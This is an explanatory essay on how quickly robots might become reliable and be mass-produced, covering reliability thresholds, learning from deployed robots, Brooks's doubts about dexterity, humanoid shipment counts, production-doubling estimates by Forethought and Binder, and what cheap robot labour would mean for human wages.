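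A robot can also finish more jobs if its errors are concentrated in some homes. Suppose it never errs in half of all homes and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it finishes 68% of 50-step jobs, compared with 61% if its errors were spread evenly. Sales would then start in the homes where it works well and reach the others later.

Today's robots are poor at retrying. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), AI agents controlling simulated robots failed in 231 of 352 attempts. In 79% of the failures, the agent stopped with time left because it had used up its planning turns, given up or wrongly declared success. Wrongly declaring success is worse than wrongly declaring failure, which leads to a few extra attempts, because it sends the robot on to the next step with the last one undone (*From Dialogue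 to Execution*, 2026).

AI Impacts argues that even a sharp threshold in usefulness need not cause a jump in value for money. If guns were a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach it. The first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump. Robot makers can likewise achieve reliability early by paying remote staff to fix errors, as Waymo does with its cars. AI Impacts admits that this argument is mostly theoretical, although nuclear weapons fit it.

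The price of the first reliable robots would help settle the matter. If they come with costly human support that companies slowly withdraw, AI Impacts is right. If an ordinary software update takes cheap robots past the threshold, its reply is wrong, because the robots' owners get the extra value without paying for it.

### Copying one policy to every robot

Developing a policy is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so a company that has sold capable robots could upgrade them all overnight, whereas manufacturers had to build each better tractor separately.

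AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied this way. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers, but each of those computers already has a slightly worse one. Copying therefore amplifies a jump that happened for some other reason, but cannot create one.

The reply is weaker for robots because a slightly worse audio player still plays music, while a robot slightly below its reliability threshold goes unused. A policy that crosses the threshold would therefore replace a human worker rather than an older policy. But few people buy robots that don't earn back their cost, so the threshold also limits how many robots could receive the update. Copying the new policy would matter most for robots that people had bought for a narrower job, or that developers had placed with customers to collect data.

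Few suitable robot bodies exist yet. According to Rachman and colleagues, manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and forecasters expect about 82,000 this year. If each of those 82,000 did one full-time job, together they would do the work of about 0.05% of employed Americans. There are also five million industrial robots, but most are bolted down and many have no cameras.

A robot policy can be copied more easily than it can be approved for use. One developer has shown a single policy running on the Apollo 2 humanoid with two different kinds of hand, and on a fixed two-armed machine. But Autonomous Intelligence's *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* explains that safety is assessed for each application under current industrial standards, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place. Although the policy might reach a thousand factories in one night,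 each factory would still have to assess it. The standard for robots that balance on legs, ISO 25785-1, is still a working draft.

The clearest evidence would be the paid hours that existing robots work in the months before and after a major update. A sharp rise across many sites at once would show that copying an update to existing robots can increase adoption quickly. If the hours rise site by site, installation and approval are limiting how fast adoption grows.

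### Learning from robots at work

Working robots record what they do. If those recordings improve the policy, and the better policy leads to more robot sales, each round brings more data than the last. In *Form Before Data*, the newsletter writer adlrocha takes Tesla as the model. Its customers have driven over 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, and the company trains its driving network on recordings from the cars.

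Tesla's record is a reason for doubt. Its customers' total is about 37 times Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, yet Waymo was carrying the public without a driver years before Tesla. adlrocha says that Waymo has been unable to match Tesla's advantage in data, which is hard to reconcile with 500,000 Waymo rides a week. The comparison shows that the company with the biggest fleet need not be first, but it does not isolate the value of data, because Waymo's cars also have more kinds of sensor and drive in areas the company has mapped.

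The loop also has to overcome diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in data adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, as in the earlier example of a scaling law. If the total stock of recordings doubles every year, the success rate rises by a steady six points a year. Progress speeds up only if the data grows by a larger factor each year than the year before. That would require sales to take off, probably because robots had passed a reliability threshold in some large market. AI Impacts says that feedback loops in general are common but very rarely become fast or persistent enough to dominate, though it would reconsider if measurements of a particular loop implied very fast growth.

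*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a small one. Four robot workstations attempted tasks such as stacking rings on a peg while an AI model monitored the camera images. When a ring caught on the tip of the peg, the model generated an instruction, such as "push the stuck ring down", and a separate recovery policy tried it. The model then checked the scene and let the robot start again. If no remedy worked, a person demonstrated what to do, and the recording went into the next round of training.

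Average success on four real tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5% as the robots trained on this experience, and to 87.5% when they could also use the recovery policy. On one task, human intervention fell from 87.5% in the first round to none in the fourth.

A fall like that lowers labour costs as well as errors. Suppose each robot attempts ten jobs an hour and one person can answer 20 calls for help an hour. That person can look after two robots if they need help with 87.5% of jobs, 20 robots at 10%, and 200 at 1%. A company could then run many more robots, and collect much more data, with the same staff.

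But Liu and colleagues tested their robots on the same workstations where the robots had practised. The argument depends on recordings from one customer's site helping at other customers' sites, which the experiment did not test. adlrocha expects the next three years to bring a widening range of narrow machines, each gathering data in its own domain. Recordings from a strawberry-picking robot may do little for one that makes beds. A better test would leave data recorded at half of a company's sites out of training, then check whether robots at the other half improve more slowly.

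### Help from AI in general

Progress in robotics might also come from outside robotics. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do every remote job could run machines too, because doing all remote work, including animation and mechanical engineering, requires mastering real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Machines under competent control can already do skilled physical work. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Even simple hands can do a lot, since amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder concludes that robots have lacked good control rather than good hardware.

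If Binder is right, forecasts based on the slow growth of robot capability could be badly wrong, because when robots become capable would depend on progress in automating office work. But Binder's conclusion is conditional, and Binder thinks current AI is not close to doing all remote work and has failed to automate Binder's own job.

Having a person control a robot directly tests the claim about hardware, because people understand the physical world well enough. In Physical Intelligence's trial, experienced operators controlling unfamiliar arms without practice succeeded in only about 80% of their shirt folds. A longer trial could give operators months of practice, then compare a full shift of work through the robot with a full shift by hand. If the results were close, better control alone could bring robots up to human level, but if not, smarter AI would still leave a gap. Remote surgery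 doesn't answer this question, because a surgeon can work slowly and has staff at the bedside.

TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’* reports that the head of Unitree, a Chinese robot manufacturer, expects a breakthrough within one to two years, powered by OpenAI's GPT-7. Unitree sells robot hardware, so it would gain if another company supplied the AI to control it.

AI can also speed up robotics research, as in a current project by Liu and colleagues. Before the real robots started, a coding agent built a simulated copy of the workstation from camera recordings and adjusted it until a replayed movement matched the video. The agent then attempted each task in the simulation, diagnosed its failures and wrote programs to correct them. The resulting system succeeded 78.8% of the time on one set of simulated tests, where the best rival succeeded 71.7% of the time, and 64.9% on another,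 where the best rival reached 38.0%.

On real robots, though, the average success rate was only 23.8% before training on real experience. Simulated practice gave the robots a start, but most of the improvement came from physical trials, which take time however capable the agent is. If physical trials take half of a project's time, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. *Embodied AI* (2025) suggests that software with fewer human bottlenecks could shorten the timeline, but how much depends on how many physical trials simulation can replace.

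Researchers are also moving from language models to physical AI. AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who quit after eight years of studying language models because he felt the fundamental research was over. More researchers should speed up progress, but they arrive a few at a time.

### One policy for many jobs

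*The case for physical AI safety* describes how robotics used to advance one narrow policy at a time, with one for stitching wounds and another for climbing stairs. Each use needed its own engineering, and a general policy would remove most of that work. Thousands of jobs too small to justify an engineer's time could then become profitable to automate within the same few years. Investors betting on this have put at least $7.9 billion into start-ups developing general robot models.

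Whether the jobs become profitable to automate together depends on how fast the cost of setting up a robot falls. Suppose that as many jobs are worth $1,000 to $10,000 to automate as are worth $10,000 to $100,000, or $100,000 to $1 million. Leaving aside the price of the robot, 37% of these jobs would be worth automating at a set-up cost of $80,000, and 70% at $8,000. A new policy that cut the cost tenfold at once would therefore make another third of the jobs worth automating together, while halving the cost every year would add about a tenth each year, a gradual change.

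A single policy may also be worse at some jobs than at others. *From Dialogue to Execution* reports that when engineers trained the general policy π0.5 on several subtasks at once, its performance collapsed on the ones with the fewest demonstrations, so they deployed a separate policy for each step. Liu and colleagues likewise kept separate policies for doing the task and for recovering from mistakes. However, Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, roughly matched the company's specialist policies.

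AI Impacts considered a related argument, that a machine able to replace a person must be adequate at every skill the job needs, and by then will be far better than people at some of them. Robot arms are already stronger and more precise than human ones, and they can work all night. If judgement is what they lack, improving it would put all these strengths to use at once. AI Impacts answers that people usually combine a machine's strengths with their own long before it can replace them, as drivers do when a computer plans their route. It concedes that some strengths can't be combined this way. For example, a robot's ability to work all night is little use to a person who has to stand beside it.

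The price of adding a task would show whether engineering costs are disappearing. If a customer's tenth task costs nearly as much to set up as the first, each task will still have to be valuable enough to cover its own engineering costs, even if developers call the policy general.

### Touch, hands and falling over

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, one of the fullest cases against an early breakthrough. His companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and sold thousands of factory robots.

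Brooks argues that in the three great successes of learning from raw data (speech recognition, image labelling and text generation), engineers first put the data into a form based on human perception or language. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep voices intelligible. Image networks detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, an idea that came from studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models work on fragments of writing. But nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so a robot that learns from video of hands misses most of what the hands felt.

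Each human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

She did still light the match, which supports both sides. One reader objected in the comments that a robot working around the clock does not need to be fast. Brooks replied that speed was not the issue and that current approaches would not learn the tasks at all. Another reader raised the case of a woman born without touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognize an object by feel and pull it out, and that factory workers do things like this all day.

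A third reader pointed out that sceptics once made a similar claim about language, saying that machines could not master it without experiencing the things words refer to. Brooks concedes in his essay that language models proved this wrong. That failed prediction is a good reason to be wary of confident claims that some kind of data can never be enough.

Newer results count against the strongest version of Brooks's view. Brooks had singled out Figure's plan to train robots on video of people, and a year later Figure reported that such video had raised its robot's success in unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56%. But the tests involved beds, towels and toys, which a robot can handle with little sense of touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already explained that folding towels suits these methods because the robot can see its grip and needs only a few centimetres of precision.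 A better test would use tasks in which the hand hides the object, such as finding keys in a bag or starting a nut on a bolt behind a pipe.

According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry, so the usual robot hand is still two parallel jaws. Newman adds that some companies have packed thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. Brooks also does not expect hardware prices to fall as computing prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that robots might be about four times larger than their work requires, so prices might eventually fall to a quarter of their current level.

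If robots are limited by their hands, the change could be less abrupt, because somebody has to design, manufacture and fit better ones, and a software update would do little for the machines already in use.

Safety could hold back walking robots even if their policies were excellent. Current humanoids stay upright by pumping energy into stiff, heavy legs, and they release that energy when they fall. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot and thinks regulators will not certify one to work among people until somebody invents a safer way of walking. A commenter, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, replied that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in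 a factory, but Brooks was unconvinced. The objection applies mainly to homes, hospitals and care homes, because robots on wheels or behind a fence avoid much of the problem.

Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He also predicts that within fifteen years the word "humanoid" will cover robots with wheels, grippers and one, two or three arms, built in different forms for different jobs. If so, companies will develop and sell robots for one kind of work at a time.

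### Will robotics have a "ChatGPT moment"?

People in the industry often call a sudden breakthrough robotics' "ChatGPT moment". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that it was "just around the corner" and a year later that it was "nearly here". OODA Loop's *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* uses the phrase to mean explosive adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, while factories have accumulated five million robots in six decades. In that sense, robots will not have a ChatGPT moment for years, however much their software improves.

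Others mean a leap in what robots can do, and here experts disagree. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun said in January that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics called the idea that more training data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed. Huang, by contrast, said in January that humanoids would match human-level ability in 2026. With a month left in the year, the best published result in unfamiliar homes is about 50% on three simple chores.

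The Information's newsletter *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* makes a less dramatic comparison, to the 2019 OpenAI language model that wrote fluent but unreliable text almost four years before ChatGPT. If robots followed the same timetable from August 2026, when the newsletter appeared, their equivalent of ChatGPT would come in about 2030. The newsletter notes that robots still struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables. The comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI could train each new model on text that already existed, while robot companies have to record most of their data.

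Abhinav Gupta, co-founder of the robot software company Skild AI, thinks the breakthrough is real but will reach customers one deployment at a time (Tutova, 2026, *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*). Skild has hundreds of robots in factories and none in ordinary homes. Gupta's account fits the evidence better than Huang's or LeCun's, since policies have clearly begun to generalize but each site still takes work.

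Some experts have still changed their expectations quickly. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, says that three years ago he would not have expected to see robots in daily life in his lifetime. A year later he would have said perhaps ten years, and now he says five to ten. Tan works for a company that develops robot policies, but he also sees results before the public does.

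## How fast could robots be built once they work?

A company can send a better policy to every robot overnight, but only to robots that have already been built. Manufacturers had shipped perhaps 60,000 humanoids by the end of September 2026, far too few to do a noticeable share of the world's physical work. How soon robots could do so depends on how quickly factories can build more.

### Humanoids today

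Market researchers disagree about how many humanoids companies ship, perhaps because they count different machines. Counterpoint Research published its figures in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Omdia's count for 2025, reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025* (2026), is lower than Counterpoint's, and IDC's (2026) is higher. Koetsier (2026) reports IDC's total for the first half of 2026 in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) adds two more counts, one of them from a Chinese industry alliance.

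| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | About 13,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | – | Over 30,000 |

Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Counterpoint. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade press, and Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian news report, both reported the figure on December 4, along with a total of over 38,000 for the first nine months. Counterpoint had forecast more than 50,000 for the year, about three times the 2025 figure. At that pace, shipments double about every seven months.

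Some forecasts now look too high. Reaching the 82,000 humanoids that Rachman and colleagues cite for this year would require another 44,000 in the last quarter. According to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,000 humanoids in the first nine months.

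### Shipped robots and working robots

Few of these machines do the jobs people usually have in mind. Counterpoint found that in the first half of 2026 over 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research or the recording of training data. Another 19% went to greeting, guiding or serving customers, 13% to factories and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months. Most industrial use is still experimental, according to a Counterpoint analyst quoted by Infox.ru.

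Most of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places. AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year. Dancing robots earn rental fees, but their sales show little about whether a robot can replace a cleaner. The clearest case of routine work is in Chinese pharmacies, where Galbot's robots have moved from a pilot to regular operation.

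TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) has the lowest shipment count but a more optimistic breakdown, with industrial and commercial uses making up over 70%. "Commercial" could include rented performers and shop guides, so the two breakdowns may not conflict much.

A shipped robot also takes time to start work. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running, then one to two weeks for each additional copy. If that holds for other factories, installation would take much longer for a first order than for a repeat order.

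### Prices and parts

Unitree's child-sized G1 sells for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated that a commercial humanoid costs between $30,000 and $150,000 to make.

Prices usually fall as factories make more of something. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. Ten doublings would take output from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million, and the cost of each from $100,000 to about $10,000. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%. After the same ten doublings, a robot would cost $60,000 at a 5% rate and $600 at a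 40% rate, which is probably less than the cost of its raw materials.

The most expensive parts are the actuators, the motorized units that move each joint. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of parts and sensors another 10 to 20%. Suppliers of actuators and of force and touch sensors are among the least ready for mass production. Robot makers can buy batteries and computing hardware from industries that already produce at scale, and McKinsey notes that motors, magnets and bearings overlap with those in electric cars.

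In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) calculated how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could support. Gears were the tightest limit. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, so most joints need a reducer, a precise set of gears that trades speed for force. Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 simple humanoids at six each. Torque sensors would run out at 1.25 million humanoids and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Camera supply would hardly be affected.

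Half a million a year is about eight times the current rate, or three doublings. If shipments kept doubling every seven months, they would reach it in less than two years. The real limit is lower, because factory robots and other machines need reducers too. It could fall much further if other makers copied Tesla's Optimus, which has dozens of actuators in its hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that this could at least triple the demand for reducers per robot. The first useful robots may not need such hands, since π0.7 folds shirts with simple grippers.

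Reducers are easier to make than computer chips because they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are thousandths of a millimetre instead of millionths. Denain and Rivière think output could quadruple by 2030 under existing plans and grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

### Robot doubling time

The robot doubling time is the time it takes for the number of working robots to double. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion means multiplying by 10,000, which takes a little over 13 doublings (2¹³ is 8,192). The result is very sensitive to the time each one takes:

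| Time per doubling | Time from 100,000 to a billion |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 2 years | 27 years |
| 6 years | 80 years |

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to Forethought. When demand for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars was strong, their numbers doubled roughly every two years.

At one doubling a year, factories would have to build around 500 million robots in the final year, several times the number of cars they build now.

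Because robots wear out, factories must build more of them than the growth in the total suggests, and replacements take up a larger share of production when growth is slow. If robots last five years and their number doubles every year, about 3% of new ones replace worn-out machines. If their number doubles every six years, 56% do.

### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought asked how fast the number of robots could double if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies but the hardware were no better than today's. It expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers.

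One estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new factories and machines each year, the stock doubles in a year, and if it makes half as much, the stock doubles in two years. So

doubling time = value of the capital ÷ value it adds each year

In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Forethought lengthens this estimate because it leaves out human labour, which is roughly half the cost of production. It then shortens the estimate because automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might raise output two to four times. Together, these adjustments bring the estimate to about a year or less. Without the guess about management, it would stay near two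 years.

The other estimate is of how quickly a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive an hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. If it were only as productive an hour as the average worker, it would take ten months.

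Doubling the number of robots would take longer than a robot takes to earn back its price, however, because that price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. The owner spreads the building's cost over many years, but to double the number of robots every few months, companies would have to build new factories just as fast and pay for them at once. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would also replace the human designers and managers whose salaries are in the robot's price. Forethought does not adjust for the possibility that wages might fall if robots became plentiful, and its calculation values the robot's work at today's wages.

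Forethought trusts the first method more but calls both rough. It closes with an even less precise estimate, that early doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Forethought also expects doublings to get faster, because halving the cost of a robot lets the same resources build twice as many. Based on experience in other industries, it guesses that the cost would halve every one to five doublings. If it halved every three, and the first doubling took a year, the 13 doublings would take less than six years instead of 13. But factories would have to build 500 million robots in the last doubling, which would take about three weeks. Forethought defends speeds like this by pointing to living things, since a population of rats can double in six weeks, though nobody has made a machine that can do anything similar.

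### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder replaced the single ratio with input-output data for the whole economy. An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

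The logic is easiest to follow with a single industry that makes everything, including its own machines. Suppose that for each dollar of yearly output it uses up a dollars of materials and energy, spends d dollars replacing worn-out equipment, and needs b dollars' worth of equipment in place. Whatever remains can go into new equipment, so the fastest possible growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) / b

With invented figures of a = 0.50, d = 0.05 and b = 0.75, g is 0.6 a year. Growth that compounds continuously doubles output in 0.693/g years, here just under 14 months. With hundreds of industries the letters become tables and the equation becomes

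x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, and A, D and B hold the materials, replacements and equipment that each one needs from the others. The largest g that solves this equation with no negative outputs is the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first essay in Binder's series, then adds the cost of replacing workers. A $30,000 robot that runs day and night replaces about four full-time workers, and a $425,000 computer server does the thinking of about 130 people. After allowing for construction delays and harder mining, Binder estimates that the economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran at an emergency pace, and in nine months if they never stopped.

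Output could grow much faster than it does now if factories could make their own robot workers, because owners could then put nearly all output into more factories. People currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories now would be pointless because nobody would be free to work in them.

The cost of robots hardly affects the result. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories kept today's hours, output would double in just over two years. Growth is limited mainly by the time it takes to build power plants, buildings and heavy machinery. The calculation is therefore less sensitive to the price of a humanoid than Forethought's payback estimate. Binder also found similar growth rates in other industrial countries, so the result is not specific to the United States.

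The calculation assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so actual growth could be faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds that a mine without people needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll department.

### Why the first doubling takes years

The American economy is very good at producing restaurants, houses and medical care, and makes comparatively few machine tools. It would have to change what it produces before it could grow at the maximum rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* works through this change for 71 industries, on the condition that nobody's consumption falls. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are already large and need expensive plants, so they grow slowest, and Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size:

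| Utilities output reaches | At today's working hours | At an emergency pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that a new factory works as soon as someone pays for it. With an average delay of about four to six months, the first doubling at an emergency pace takes about four years instead of 2.4. In the model, robots multiply much faster than the economy as a whole, reaching over 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight at an emergency pace.

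Investors could start by committing a small share of the economy. In a simpler version of the model, where a self-reproducing robot industry grows beside the ordinary economy, total output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of national income. If they put in 0.1%, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because most of the growth comes from compounding. But the model assumes that robots and automated factories already work well, and Binder concedes that investors might take time to shift their money and builders might take time to learn.

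### Factories and wartime conversion

Denain and Rivière exclude robots that build robots and assume that ordinary managers and workers run everything, which makes their study a useful check on the theory. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which are modest numbers for a national economy.

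Wars show what happens when demand for a complicated product suddenly becomes almost unlimited. Denain and Rivière compare how fast yearly production grew before and after each shock. Their growth rates translate into these doubling times for yearly output:

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 37 months | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
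| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 30 months | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | No growth | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 80 months | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | No growth | 16 months |

So yearly doublings are physically possible for a few years, even with human workers and old technology. But governments in the Second World War could order car makers to build weapons and could ration civilian purchases, and production collapsed once the orders stopped. Synthetic rubber, the fastest-growing industry in the table, still took four years to become large. A country can also convert its existing factories only once, so a few years of wartime growth do not show that 13 doublings in a row are possible.

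Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, plausibly 5 to 10 million, and more than 15 million only if things went unusually well. At the plausible rate, several million robots would be in use by then, which is about six of the 13 doublings from 100,000 to a billion. The other seven would take until about 2038 at one year each, or until the mid-2040s at two years each.

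### Objections

Both calculations begin after the hardest step, with AI that can already do all human cognitive work and control machines as well as people do. It is disputed whether the first ability would bring the second. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the analysis estimates the maximum speed of such an explosion in a world that might not arrive, and it has little on robots that can do only some jobs.

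Some tasks may remain that only people can do. Binder answers that workers freed from other tasks could take these over. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This assumes that all of them could do the work. If only a quarter could learn it, the limit would be fivefold. If robots could do three-quarters of tasks, which is Anthropic's estimate for physical work in limited settings, the limit would be fourfold even if everybody could move.

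Economists who study automation tend to stress this kind of limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect "weak links" to slow any growth explosion. A weak link is a task that limits total output however much the other tasks improve, because they cannot make up for it. They estimate that in recent decades the machines doing automated tasks have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than the people doing the other tasks. Over the same period, the American economy has grown only a few per cent a year.

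The two sides partly measure different things. Jones and Tonetti study the whole economy, of which schools and hospitals are a large part. Binder counts only physical output, so the work of babysitters and doctors doesn't affect the growth rate. Steel and robot production could double every year while people waited as long as ever for a nurse. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are really forecasting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology.

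Materials seem a weaker constraint. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would have little effect. The average grade of mined copper has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and halving the grade doubles the rock miners must process, but aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen each doubling towards two years.

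Commenters on the first essay argued that the real limit could instead be computer chips, because chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment needed and that building more capacity can offset a longer wait for them, but admitted to not having studied the question in detail. For now the commenters have the stronger argument, because averages across broad industries could easily hide a single machine that only one company knows how to make.

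Another commenter asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. In the model, most output is machinery used to make more machinery, and other commenters suggested arms races or competition between companies could keep owners investing. If owners preferred to consume more, growth would slow but not stop. Even with 80% of national income going to consumption, utilities output doubles in under six years, not counting construction delays.

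Regulation could hold robots back for longer than any of these. Binder expects it to slow their spread but not stop it, because a state or country that banned them would see its neighbours grow rich. Binder also treats a few years of slow adoption as negligible next to the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a few years' delay is a large part of the time a mid-career nurse or builder has left to adapt.

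## Could people lose their advantage in physical work?

How much a nurse or a builder could lose when robots arrive depends on what an hour of human work is worth afterwards. Even if robots became better than people at every physical task, people could still do useful work, but economists disagree about whether it would pay enough to live on.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

Suppose a robot can make 20 welds or clean 4 hotel rooms in an hour, while a person can make 2 welds or clean 1 room. The robot has the absolute advantage in both jobs, because it gets more done per hour. Comparative advantage depends on what each gives up:

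| | Welds per hour | Rooms per hour | Welds given up to clean one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The person gives up fewer welds by cleaning than the robot does, so the person has the comparative advantage in cleaning and the robot has it in welding. Suppose they have an hour and must clean one room. If the person welds for the whole hour while the robot cleans the room and then welds, they make 17 welds in total. If the person cleans the room and the robot welds for the whole hour, they make 20.

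The person's pay depends on what else the robot could earn. While robots are scarce and a weld sells for $5, a robot that cleans a room gives up $25 worth of welds, so a person can charge up to $25 for cleaning it. If manufacturers build so many robots that an hour of robot time costs $1, a robot can clean a room for 25 cents, and an hour of human cleaning is worth no more than that. An hour of human welding would bring in 10 cents. The person still has the comparative advantage in cleaning, because the robot still gives up five welds per room and the person only two. But the pay has fallen by 99%, which is usually what people mean by workers "losing their comparative advantage".

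Robot labor could plausibly cost about a dollar an hour. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost $1.14 an hour, before electricity and repairs.

The cleaner's loss depends on what the cleaner needs to buy. Welds now cost 5 cents each, so an hour's pay still buys five of them. But robots cannot make land, and if a bedroom still rents for $20 a day, the cleaner has to work 80 hours to rent it for one day.

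### Which resource would stay scarce?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did everything better. Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing power that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, but using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up the $2,000 of engineering work, so the human keeps the job.

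Smith's argument requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of computing power. If the scarce resource is instead energy or land, which people also need, AI's owners might outbid them for it. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that good jobs were possible but not guaranteed, and favoured legal limits on how much land and energy data centres could take.

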